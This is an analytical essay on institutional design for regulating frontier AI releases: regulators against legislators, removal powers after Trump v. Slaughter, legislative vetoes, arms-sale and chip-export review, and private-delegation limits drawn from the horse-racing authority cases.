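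Capture can also lead to refusals, because a company may want the regulator to block its rivals. Rasser says the June shutdown of Anthropic's models began after Amazon's researchers reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon's motives are hard to judge because it sells its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic, and its report may have been right. Rasser is worried because officials acted on a competitor's private claim without an independent check.

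Foreign competition usually pushes officials towards approval. Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that other countries will keep producing frontier models whatever American regulators do, and that anyone will be able to download some of them. Refusing a release would then remove little of the danger. Rasser similarly argues that sudden shutdowns could push customers towards Chinese models that are cheaper and nearly as good.

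Foreign competition deserves some weight in the public's calculation, because approving an American model adds less harm if a foreign one can already do the same damage. But officials may also count a sale lost to a foreign company as a cost to the public, even though customers abroad still get a model. Suppose the regulators of two countries each add 2 points to the cost of a refusal to account for lost sales. In the earlier example, the cost rises from 1 to 3, so each regulator accepts risks of up to 25% instead of 10%. Both countries get more dangerous models, and neither gains an advantage because both have relaxed their standards by the same amount.

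### Who can fire the regulator

Legislatures have often tried to shield regulators from political pressure by limiting when a president can fire them. In the United States this has become much harder. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He cited none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

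On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction on the president was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on to create independent commissions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf.

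The ruling makes an argument about accountability. Roberts quoted *Federalist 70* on how shared power hides faults, and reasoned that officials answer to the president, who answers to the people. An official whom nobody elected and nobody can fire does escape that chain. But the argument works only if voters can see what the president did, and the White House has not published its framework for reviewing AI models. Voters also judge thousands of decisions with a single vote, and a president in a second term will not face them again.

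The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the limits of the ruling. Strictly, the Court decided only the case of the Federal Trade Commission. It did not define the outer bounds of executive power, settle the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or say whether the president can directly fire "inferior officers", whom the head of an agency may appoint. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 on the same day, it kept the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her case continues, as Ballotpedia reports.

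An AI regulator would probably not fit any of these exceptions. According to the Court, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, and ordering a company to withhold a model clearly does that. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act draft would change little here, because they give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president could already dismiss at will. The decision matters more to anyone who wants a separate agency with some independence.

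Congress can still make interference harder by requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a majority large enough that at least one member from the other party has to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules might leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. In an AI agency, a deadlock would block every new model or let every one through, depending on the default.

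### Would a formal agency be more political?

An official who can lose their job for displeasing the president may hold companies to different risk limits. Suppose two companies each submit a model that has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the president likes the first company, the official might approve its model under a 25% limit and block the second company's model under a 1% limit. To detect this, someone would have to compare the evidence on the two models, not just count approvals.

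The Cato Institute thinks any government agency with power over AI releases is likely to become captured, favour some companies for political reasons and leave everyone unsure of the law. It considers retaliation an especially serious danger because AI models produce speech. Castro agrees that political judgements would influence technical decisions, and adds that companies would compete to please regulators instead of improving their models.

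Yet Cato thinks the practice that has developed since June is in some ways worse than formal licensing. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a law that defines its powers and with oversight from Congress. When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models, it gave no public reasons, the company had to negotiate in private, and according to Cato the evidence was only verbal. Cato wants Congress to replace this practice with a system that applies only to significant risks and puts firm limits on officials.

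At the other end of American politics, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly argues that the president now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. In its hypothetical examples, the administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and secretly denies it to the Democrats, or holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family has invested. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants any order restricting a model to come with public disclosure and a right to challenge it in court, and suggests that Congress might be able to overrule it.

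Rasser argues that capture and politicisation, which people fear in a formal agency, are already faults of the present practice. He writes that the outcome in June depended on which chief executive had which cabinet secretary's phone number. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews each model for 30 days before release and publishes written findings. Fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, and public money instead of industry fees, would help protect it from pressure.

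The June events support much of this reply. In May, Castro warned that a pre-approval system would let the government hold up a company's models for political reasons. Weeks later, the government took two models offline without such a system. A new law might not protect companies either, unless it also stopped the government from blocking models in the older ways.

Rasser's proposal of fixed terms is weaker, because the president dismissed Slaughter despite her seven-year term. Rasser's article appeared three weeks after the *Slaughter* ruling but doesn't discuss it. The written findings would probably protect the agency better, because a court or a congressional committee could still read them after the person who signed them had left. If the agency approved one company's model and refused a similar one from a company in dispute with the president, it would have to explain the difference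 in its findings.

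## How legislators use a power to block

Some people who distrust an AI agency would rather give the final decision to elected legislators. Legislatures already have many powers to approve or reject what experts and officials submit to them, and how they use those powers suggests what they would do with AI.

### Experts draft and the assembly votes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought a large assembly was as unfit to write laws as to run a government department. In chapter 5 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed that a commission no bigger than a cabinet should draft every bill. The Crown would appoint its members for five years. Parliament could pass a bill, reject it or send it back for more work, but could not alter it. Mill described the commission as supplying "the element of intelligence" and Parliament as supplying the will.

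Mill's Parliament had more than a veto, because it could order the commission to draft a law for a particular purpose, and commissioners who refused had to resign. A regulator that can only block releases has neither of these powers over an AI developer.

The United States closed military bases between 1988 and 2005 in much the way Mill suggested. Independent commissions drew up five lists of bases to close, and each took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Congress never rejected one, and in 2005 a resolution to reject the last list failed in the House by 324 votes to 85. A member whose town was losing a base could vote against the closures, knowing they would probably happen anyway.

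In the agenda-setter model, voters do badly when they can't amend a proposal. But *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987), by Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel, identifies a reason for a legislature to give up amendments voluntarily. A committee has less reason to do the work of finding out what a bill would do if the full house will use the committee's findings to write a different bill.

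Suppose a house is writing safety rules for a new kind of AI system. It wants safeguards at level 4 if the system is fairly harmless and level 10 if it is dangerous, and it thinks the two are equally likely. The committee wants safeguards one level weaker, at 3 or 9. Each side loses a point for every level between the final rules and what it wants, and the committee loses another 2.5 points if it makes the effort to find out whether the system is dangerous.

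If the house can amend the bill, it will set safeguards at 4 or 10 after the committee reports what it found, so the committee loses 1 point. If the committee doesn't investigate, the house guesses 7, and the committee loses 3 points on average. Investigating would therefore save the committee 2 points, but it would lose 2.5 points by doing the work. So the committee doesn't investigate, and the house loses 3 points as well.

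If the house can only vote yes or no, the committee can propose exactly what it wants. Under this rule, investigating saves the committee 3 points, so it investigates. The house accepts the bill and loses 1 point, because rejecting it would leave no safeguards and the house would lose 3.

This works only if the two sides want similar things. If the committee wanted safeguards 4 steps weaker, the house would lose 4 points by accepting its bills and would do better to guess. The argument therefore supports a yes-or-no vote by a legislature on standards from an agency it broadly trusts. It is weaker for a regulator facing a developer, because their wishes are usually further apart and because the developer learns a lot about its model by building it, so it needs less reward for becoming informed.

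### What Congress lost in 1983

From 1932, Congress often gave the executive a power but kept the right to cancel particular uses of it without the president's signature, sometimes by a vote of one chamber. By 1983, nearly 200 statutes contained such a "legislative veto".

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa. In 1974 an immigration judge found that deporting him would cause extreme hardship and let him stay. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and in December 1975 the House overruled six of the 340 that a committee had reviewed, including Chadha's. The House held no debate or recorded vote, and members had not seen a printed copy of the resolution.

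In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down this veto by seven votes to two. It held that when Congress changes someone's legal rights, both chambers must pass the measure and present it to the president. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the House had judged an individual's case like a court, but without a hearing, a right to counsel or settled rules. A House vote on one company's AI model would raise the same objection.

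The *Chadha* ruling made it much harder for Congress to stop something a president wants. One chamber could once do it with a simple majority. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The older practice partly survives by agreement. Louis Fisher, a specialist on Congress, counted more than 400 new legislative vetoes in the two decades after the ruling. Agencies often respect these vetoes because they depend on the same committees for money.

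### Cancelling an agency's rules

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gave Congress a faster way to cancel federal rules. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can strike one down by joint resolution. The Senate can pass the resolution with a simple majority, without the 60 votes normally needed to end a filibuster, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). The law fixes the resolution's wording, so Congress can cancel a rule but can't amend it or attach reasons. The agency may not issue another rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress authorises it. The Act also bars courts from reviewing what Congress does under it, according to Hart-Curran's *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026).

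Congress cancelled one rule in the first 20 years of the Congressional Review Act, 16 in Trump's first term, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. By mid-October 2026 the current Congress had cancelled 23 in all, according to Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026). That brings the total under the Act to 43. Agencies had issued more than 109,000 rules by March 2025, and members of Congress had introduced over 500 resolutions to cancel rules, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. Congress has therefore cancelled fewer than one rule in 2,500.

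This pattern arises mostly because resolutions need the president's signature. A president rarely wants to lose a rule that his own officials wrote, and presidents have vetoed 17 of the resolutions, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Legislators have mainly used the power against the other party. Nearly all the successful resolutions followed a change of president, when one party controlled both Congress and the White House and could undo the previous administration's last rules.

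The small number of cancelled rules understates the Act's effect, much as a count of vetoes understates a president's influence over bills. The Biden administration finished its most important rules early in 2024 so that the next Congress couldn't use the Act to cancel them. The Regulatory Review counts more than 100 major rules from the period still open to cancellation, excluding those issued under court-approved deadlines. Congress cancelled two of them.

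In 2025 Congress also used the Act to cancel three waivers that looked more like licences than rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had granted them to California so that it could set stricter vehicle emission standards than the federal ones. The EPA had treated each waiver as a decision on one applicant's request rather than a rule. Congress cancelled them even though the Senate parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what counts as a rule, agreed with the EPA. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, some for standards dating back to 2009, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers To Congress*. California is suing over both actions.

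An agency's approval of an AI model would also be a decision on one applicant's request. If the courts let the waiver resolutions stand, a future Congress might be able to cancel an approval years later without giving reasons. It might also cancel an emergency order that had blocked a model. The model would then go back on sale, and the ban on similar rules might prevent the agency from repeating the order. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has read that ban narrowly, so the risk that the agency could not repeat the order may be smaller than it looks.

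### Why no vote has stopped an arms sale

Since 1976 the executive branch has had to notify Congress before major arms sales, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block a sale, and none has succeeded, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026).

The original law let the two chambers block an arms sale without the president. After *Chadha*, Congress switched to joint resolutions, which the president who proposed the sale can veto. Congress came closest to blocking a sale in 1986, when both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. By then he had dropped the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles that worried senators most. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia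 and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes.

Congress has more influence before the formal notice. By custom, the State Department confidentially tells the relevant committees about a sale, typically 20 to 40 days earlier. If a committee's chair or its senior opposition member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally won't send the formal notice until the two sides settle the dispute. The administration avoids a public fight that might embarrass an ally, and Congress gets concessions without a vote.

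A hold is only a custom, though. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in sales to Israel. The committee's only legal remedy was another joint resolution.

This arrangement is bad for accountability even when it works. Voters can see the resolutions, which don't stop sales, but not the holds, which sometimes do. If a hold delayed weapons that an ally badly needed, or a committee chair lifted one in return for something unrelated, the public would probably never find out.

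Congress can also block a particular product by passing an ordinary law, but it needs the executive to enforce that law. In April 2024, Congress barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump took office three days later and told the Justice Department not to enforce it.

### Votes on chips, definitions and companies

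The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would apply a procedure modelled on the one for arms sales to the advanced chips that train and run AI models. The Commerce Department would have to send two committees each licence application to sell such chips to China or any of five other countries at least 30 days before approving it. The committees would receive the buyer's name, the number of chips, the licence conditions and the department's analysis, along with any dissenting assessment from the Director of National Intelligence. The public now learns far less than this about a chip licence.

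The power to block is much weaker than the right to see the papers. Congress would have to enact a joint resolution within the 30 days. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If he took all ten before vetoing the resolution, both chambers would have about 18 days in total to pass it and override the veto.

In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to pass a revised version that kept the 30-day review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and banned exports of more powerful ones. In April the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept the ban and the notice to Congress but left out the vote to block a licence. Congress can pass a law against a sale at any time, so leaving out the vote removes little except a fast track for the resolution.

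By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the measure into the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. She describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation beyond the H200, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban. Neither account mentions a vote on individual licences.

Congress has to pass a ban only once, and the ban then binds a president who would otherwise approve sales. It can also remain after the reasons for it have gone. Khawam argues that a review of each sale would adapt better, because a statutory ban stays in place through inertia. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, gives the example of the 1998 defence bill, which he voted for. The bill classed commercial satellites as munitions, to keep rocket technology from China.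 Foreign firms responded by marketing satellites with no American parts, and Congress did not let the president loosen the rule until the start of 2013.

The author opposes the chip bills, and his comparison is imperfect. The satellite rule also burdened sales to allies, whereas the chip ban covers a short list of adversaries. Both versions of the Act also make it easier for trusted American companies to use chips elsewhere. But the satellite rule seems to have been a wrongful refusal that lasted more than a decade, and nobody in particular had to answer for it.

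An earlier bill from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi would reverse the default by requiring each shipment of advanced chips to China to get approval from the Commerce Department and then a joint resolution allowing it, according to Congress.wiki. Humanitarian uses and a few others would be exempt. Congress enacted 121 laws in total between January 2025 and mid-October 2026, so requiring a new law for every shipment would be close to a ban.

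The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give Congress a vote on which models the law covers. Developers would have to put their most advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them. The bill defines those systems by the computing used to train them, starting at 10^26 operations. The department could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

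If Congress did nothing, the old definition would therefore stay in force. If developers learned to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, they could release it without the test until both chambers and the president agreed on new wording. The clause stops officials from quietly extending their own power, but it also means the law could soon fail to cover the models it was meant for.

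The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change that figure by a "delegated act", a rule that fills in the details of a law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720, and no president can veto its objection.

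Parliament sometimes uses this power. In September 2016 it rejected, by 602 votes to 4, the Commission's rules on what firms must tell small investors about complicated products. The Commission rewrote them, and the law took effect a year late. In July 2022, 278 members voted to reject an act that labelled some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments, short of the 353 needed. But Parliament has no vote on whether the Commission should restrict or recall a particular model, because such a decision isn't a delegated act.

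Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would involve legislators most directly, by having Congress approve the largest AI companies. American states used to charter companies this way, each by a separate act of the legislature. During the nineteenth century they moved to general laws that let any company register if it met the conditions, partly because of favouritism and bribery. Legislators voting on a company would also know little about the models it will build two years later.

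### Taking positions and waiting for complaints

*Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), by the political scientist David Mayhew, offers an explanation for 300 resolutions that stopped no sales. It assumes that members of Congress care only about re-election and works out how they would behave. One of their main activities is "position taking", or making public statements that voters or donors will like. Mayhew argues that members gain from these statements whether or not anything comes of them.

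A power to object suits position taking. A senator can introduce a resolution against an unpopular AI model, give a speech and vote for it, while expecting a presidential veto. If the model later does harm, the senator can point to that vote, and if the model turns out to be useful, the vote did no harm. But some of the resolutions probably did more than let senators take a position. Reagan gave up the Stingers under threat of a resolution, and a large vote can show a president that the next sale may meet opposition.

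Legislators also have good reasons not to inspect everything themselves. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compare two ways of watching an agency. In a "police patrol", legislators examine a sample of its decisions for mistakes. With a "fire alarm", they give citizens and interest groups the means to find out what the agency is doing and to complain, and they act when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz think legislators prefer fire alarms because this method lets them skip decisions that bother nobody and get credit for helping people who complain.

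By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. The public learned the figure on 19 November, when Representative Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records. He did so 12 days after a *New York Times* investigation of the buyers and during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. The alarm may have come in time, because none of the chips had shipped by May and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. But journalists raised it, and an unrelated scandal drew attention to it.

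Legislators can rely less on complaints to oversee a regulator of AI models, because a developer knows at once when the regulator's decision has hurt it, while the public often doesn't. They would hear mainly from developers before a release and from victims after a disaster.

Companies also lobby against powers they dislike. Senator Jim Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying chips. Congress dropped the Act from the 2025 defence bill. Shortly before the House committee voted on AI OVERWATCH, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days in very similar words, and two of the posts contained the same typo. Nobody has shown who organised this. The committee's 42–2 vote for the bill suggests the posts didn't work there.

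### Regulators and legislators compared

The table describes an American AI agency of the kind the current bills would create, and Congress with a power to block individual releases.

| | Regulator | Legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Technical staff, though the government's AI testing office is small | A few committee staff; most members know little about AI |
| Time | Can decide within weeks | Must pass a law, and have long recesses |
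| Access to secrets | Can see test results, if the law requires developers to share them | Committees get classified briefings; most members vote without them |
| Exposure to voters | Indirect, through a president who can dismiss the agency's head | Direct, but voters judge a member's whole record |
| Duty to give reasons | Yes, where the law requires written findings | None |
| Review by courts | Usually available for a final decision | Mostly limited to whether the vote was constitutional |
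| Doing nothing | The default decides, but one agency has to explain it | The default decides, and 535 members can each blame the others |
| Lobbying | Private meetings, and staff who may want jobs in the industry | Campaign money, public pressure and trades over unrelated bills |

An agency is more likely to wrongly approve some models and wrongly block others, depending on its deadline and on whom its leaders fear. If Congress had to vote against a release to stop it, its errors would mostly be wrongful approvals. The record on arms sales suggests this, and a president who wanted the model released could veto any block. If a release needed Congress's approval, its slowness would lead to wrongful refusals. When Congress does act, it is likely to ban a whole class of products and keep the ban too long.

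The agency is also easier to hold to account for its mistakes. A committee can summon its head, a court can read its findings, and the president can fire its leaders. Legislators face elections, and AI mattered in the last one. An exit poll in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so some of the 56% may have been angry about their local power supply rather than judging how a member voted on a model.

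A legislative veto also makes the legislature a worse judge of the agency. Suppose a committee reviews a model in confidence and raises no objection, and the model then shuts down hospitals. The committee that should question the agency would be investigating a release it had also allowed. Its members would have a reason to blame the agency for hiding something, or to hold no hearing at all.

### Should only elected people decide?

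The case for leaving the decision to elected people is that it depends on more than facts. If a model might cure diseases and might also help someone attack a hospital, deciding whether to release it requires judging how much danger people should live with for a benefit. Technical training doesn't give an official a better claim to make that judgment than anyone else has. Voters can see from a recorded vote what a member of Congress did, and they can vote the member out.

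Justice Byron White made a related argument in his dissent in *Chadha*. Without a legislative veto, he wrote, Congress must either write impossibly detailed laws or hand over its power to officials it can't control. Republicans in Congress have pressed a broader version of the argument with the REINS Act, which would stop any major federal rule from taking effect until both chambers approved it. The House has passed the bill several times since 2011, but it has not become law.

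The argument is strongest where an agency would be setting its own limits, for example by deciding which models the law covers. It is weaker for a single release, because members would have about 30 days to judge evidence that most of them couldn't see. Many would follow their party or a lobbyist, and voters would learn from the recorded vote whose side a member was on but little about whether the model was safe. Elected officials also already control the agency, through the statute that creates it and a president who can now dismiss its leaders more easily.

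Congress could settle the question of values without voting on individual models by writing into law how much worse it considers a wrongful approval than a wrongful refusal. Or it could ask the agency to propose a figure and then vote yes or no on it, as Mill's Parliament would have done. The agency would apply the figure to each model, and a committee could ask afterwards whether it had. In practice, legislators often write phrases such as "unreasonable risk" into a statute and leave officials to decide what they mean. Critics of unelected regulators can fairly complain about this, but the fault lies mostly in how Congress writes laws.

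## Rules that keep developers and regulators answerable

Since 2022, American judges have disagreed about whether a federal agency controls the private body that writes safety rules for horse racing if the agency can only reject what that body proposes. The same problem would arise under any law that let private organisations judge AI developers.

### The horse-racing case

More than 400 thoroughbreds died from racing injuries in the United States in 2019, and the death rate was much higher than in Europe or Asia, according to SCOTUSblog. The next year Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which put a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing national rules on doping, medication and track safety. Four of its nine board members come from the industry. The rules take effect only if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves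 them, but the original law required the FTC to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act and with rules it had already approved. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's policy.

In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled the law unconstitutional. The court relied on the principle that a private body may help the government if it works under an agency with authority over it. The FTC lacked that authority because it had to accept the private body's policy choices. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the principle to two cases about coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest producers and their miners could agree on wages and hours that also bound smaller rivals. Four years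 later it upheld a new version, in which boards of producers could only propose prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them.

Congress amended the law within weeks, and the FTC can now cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld the amended law in 2023. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, agrees about the rules. Its opinion in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) says the problem was that the FTC couldn't second-guess the rules, not that a private body proposed them. Because the FTC can now change a bad horseshoe rule, it has to answer for leaving one in place.

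The two courts still disagree about punishment. The Authority can investigate people, search their premises, fine them and sue them without asking the FTC. The FTC can review a fine only after the Authority imposes it, and the fine normally takes effect at once. The Authority fined one vet $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months because he forgot to clear two buckets of a newly banned substance out of his trailer. An FTC judge upheld the penalty, and the Commission declined to review it. The Fifth Circuit thinks review after a penalty is imposed comes too late.

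The Sixth Circuit thinks later review is enough, partly because the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before acting. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) defends the law with the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. An FTC judge can watch the same video of the race and decide afresh. Later review works in that case, but it is less convincing for a search, which nobody can undo, or for a trainer who settles because the ban has already started.

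The Supreme Court has not yet resolved the disagreement. In October 2024 it suspended an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling against the enforcement powers, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* recounts. On 30 June 2025 it set aside the decisions of the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits and told them to reconsider. It had just decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in which it accepted a private company's role in estimating the costs of a telephone subsidy fund because the company's recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

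The Sixth Circuit again upheld the whole law in December 2025, and the Fifth Circuit again struck down its enforcement powers in June 2026. In August the government asked the Supreme Court to take the Fifth Circuit case, and the request was still pending in early September, according to the Congressional Research Service. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* notes that the Act was still in force in June, although an injunction stops the Authority from enforcing it against Louisiana's broadcasts to other states.

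Some of the people the Authority regulates already treat the FTC as its superior. The owner of the Kentucky Derby wrote to the FTC in September asking it to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls (Tupikova, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*, 2026).

### What it means for private AI verifiers

The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would have much less power than the Authority. They would assess the largest developers and report to the Commerce Department, but only the Secretary could block a model. The department would license the verifiers and check every element of their testing plans. This arrangement looks safe under the *Consumers' Research* test, and the Fifth Circuit's main objection wouldn't apply, because nothing would happen to a developer until an official acted.

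The legal risk would grow if Congress forbade any release that a private verifier hadn't approved. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, complains that under the FRONTIER Act nobody, public or private, has to decide whether a model should be released. Sexton thinks leaving the decision to verifiers might protect it from political interference. But a private company could then block another company's product without any official's agreement. Congress could probably avoid this problem by making the verifier's refusal a recommendation that took effect only if an official confirmed it.

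An AI law could also repeat the mistake in the original racing law. Anthropic's June framework lists several optional safeguards against overreach by the agency. One would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of risk. If a qualified evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was safe, the agency would have no ground to intervene, much as the FTC had none over the horseshoes. This limit may well be constitutional, because an evaluator's clean report doesn't force anyone to do anything. But it would give the agency an excuse for many dangerous releases.

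In another challenge, Gulf Coast Racing, one of the plaintiffs, wants the Supreme Court to treat the Authority's directors as federal officers, whom the president, a department head or a court must appoint. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* likewise argues that Congress can't avoid the Constitution by giving government power to a private company. If the Court agreed, AI verifiers with the power to block models would probably need government appointments too.

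An agency can pass the constitutional say-so test without being accountable. An official who signed every verifier's report without reading it would pass, as long as nothing took effect before the signature. Whether anyone has to explain those signatures depends on more ordinary rules, most of which have drawbacks.

### Reasons, names and standards

When a regulator publishes its reasons, courts, committees and journalists can question them. Sexton complains that the Trump administration lifted its controls on Anthropic's models in June without explaining the decision or saying which changes had made the models safe. That is slightly unfair, since a letter listing the company's promises became public, but the letter doesn't show why those promises were enough.

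The reasons for an approval matter as much as the reasons for a refusal. Since 2007, American law has required the FDA to publish its review file when it approves a new kind of drug, including any disagreements among its reviewers. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although its outside advisers had voted that the evidence was inadequate. The published file showed that the agency's statisticians had also opposed approval. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the company.

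A full explanation of why an AI model is dangerous might teach criminals how to use it. Anthropic's framework would let developers cut trade secrets and dangerous details from their public documents, as long as they cut no more than necessary and noted what kind of information was missing. An agency could follow the same rule and give the complete explanation to a committee of Congress. But committee members can't cite a secret file in public to argue that the agency was wrong, so voters learn less than if it were published.

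When the reasons for a decision include the name of the person who made it, people in a large organisation find it harder to blame each other. Anthropic's framework would require each developer to name the corporate officer mainly responsible for carrying out its safety policy. Drug law partly applies this principle to the government. The published file on an approval names the FDA staff who took part, but only those who consent.

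Naming an official could make them like the frightened one in the earlier example, who refuses any model with a risk above 1%. A legislature can reduce that fear by judging officials on the evidence they had at the time, as Carpenter and Ting suggest for drugs. It also has to make sure that the named official made the decision. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can more easily tell an agency's head what to sign, so the record would need to include any instructions from superiors.

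Public standards, written before anyone applies, make it easier to see whether an agency favours some developers over others. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities to Fable 5, but the government responded to it very differently. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. China already does something similar with fixed pass marks for test answers, although developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen.

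Standards also take time to write and quickly go out of date. The July FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its first rules, with public consultation. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. But they also give a legal reason to write specific standards. The First Amendment may protect some of what AI models produce, so a court might treat a ban on release as a restraint on speech. They expect an approval system to survive a legal challenge if it has clear rules and fair procedures.

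### Deadlines, conditions and expiry dates

With a deadline, an agency can't block a model just by never making a decision, but the law must also say what happens if the deadline passes without one. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If officials don't ask for more information in that time, the companies can go ahead. This default is sensible for mergers because most are harmless, but it is riskier for AI models, especially if the developer publishes the weights.

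The horse-racing law also sets a deadline, giving the FTC 60 days to decide on a proposed rule, but the rule can't take effect without the FTC's approval even if the deadline passes. An AI law could copy this and require a late agency to explain the delay to Congress. The developer would still lose money while it waited, and officials might approve a doubtful model to avoid the embarrassment of explaining a delay, as some FDA reviewers may have done.

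Letting an agency attach conditions to a release reduces the developer's bargaining advantage, but it also makes the agency partly responsible for the design, as the FTC became when it gained the power to change racing rules. Developers can use that shared responsibility as a legal defence. A law can limit this defence by letting developers add safeguards without permission and by requiring a record of which conditions each side proposed. A committee could also use that record to check whether the agency had improved the release or just accepted it.

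Orders that expire, like the FRONTIER Act's 90-day blocks, guard against bans like the satellite export rule, which nobody in particular had to defend. Sexton also wants time limits on decisions to release a model. Similarly, under European drug law, a new medicine's authorisation normally lasts five years, and regulators review its benefits and risks before renewing it.

Keeping six models off the market for a year would take about 24 new findings under the FRONTIER Act, and a developer that knows its regulator is short of people can wait. Expiring approvals have a similar weakness, because by the time one comes up for renewal, thousands of businesses may depend on the model and the regulator may feel unable to refuse.

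### A judge before and a recall afterwards

Officials who need a judge's consent to block a model can't easily use that power to punish a company they dislike. Similarly, American competition agencies generally have to persuade a court before they can stop a merger. The drawback is that the model may stay available until the judge decides.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model already on sale is dangerous. Each day it does 49 points of harm if it is dangerous and 1 point of good if it is safe, and the judge needs 20 days to decide. Leaving the model online until then does an expected 98 points of harm (10% × 49 × 20), while taking it offline loses an expected 18 points of good (90% × 1 × 20). If the chance of danger is 1%, the expected losses are 9.8 and 19.8 points, so it is better to leave the model online.

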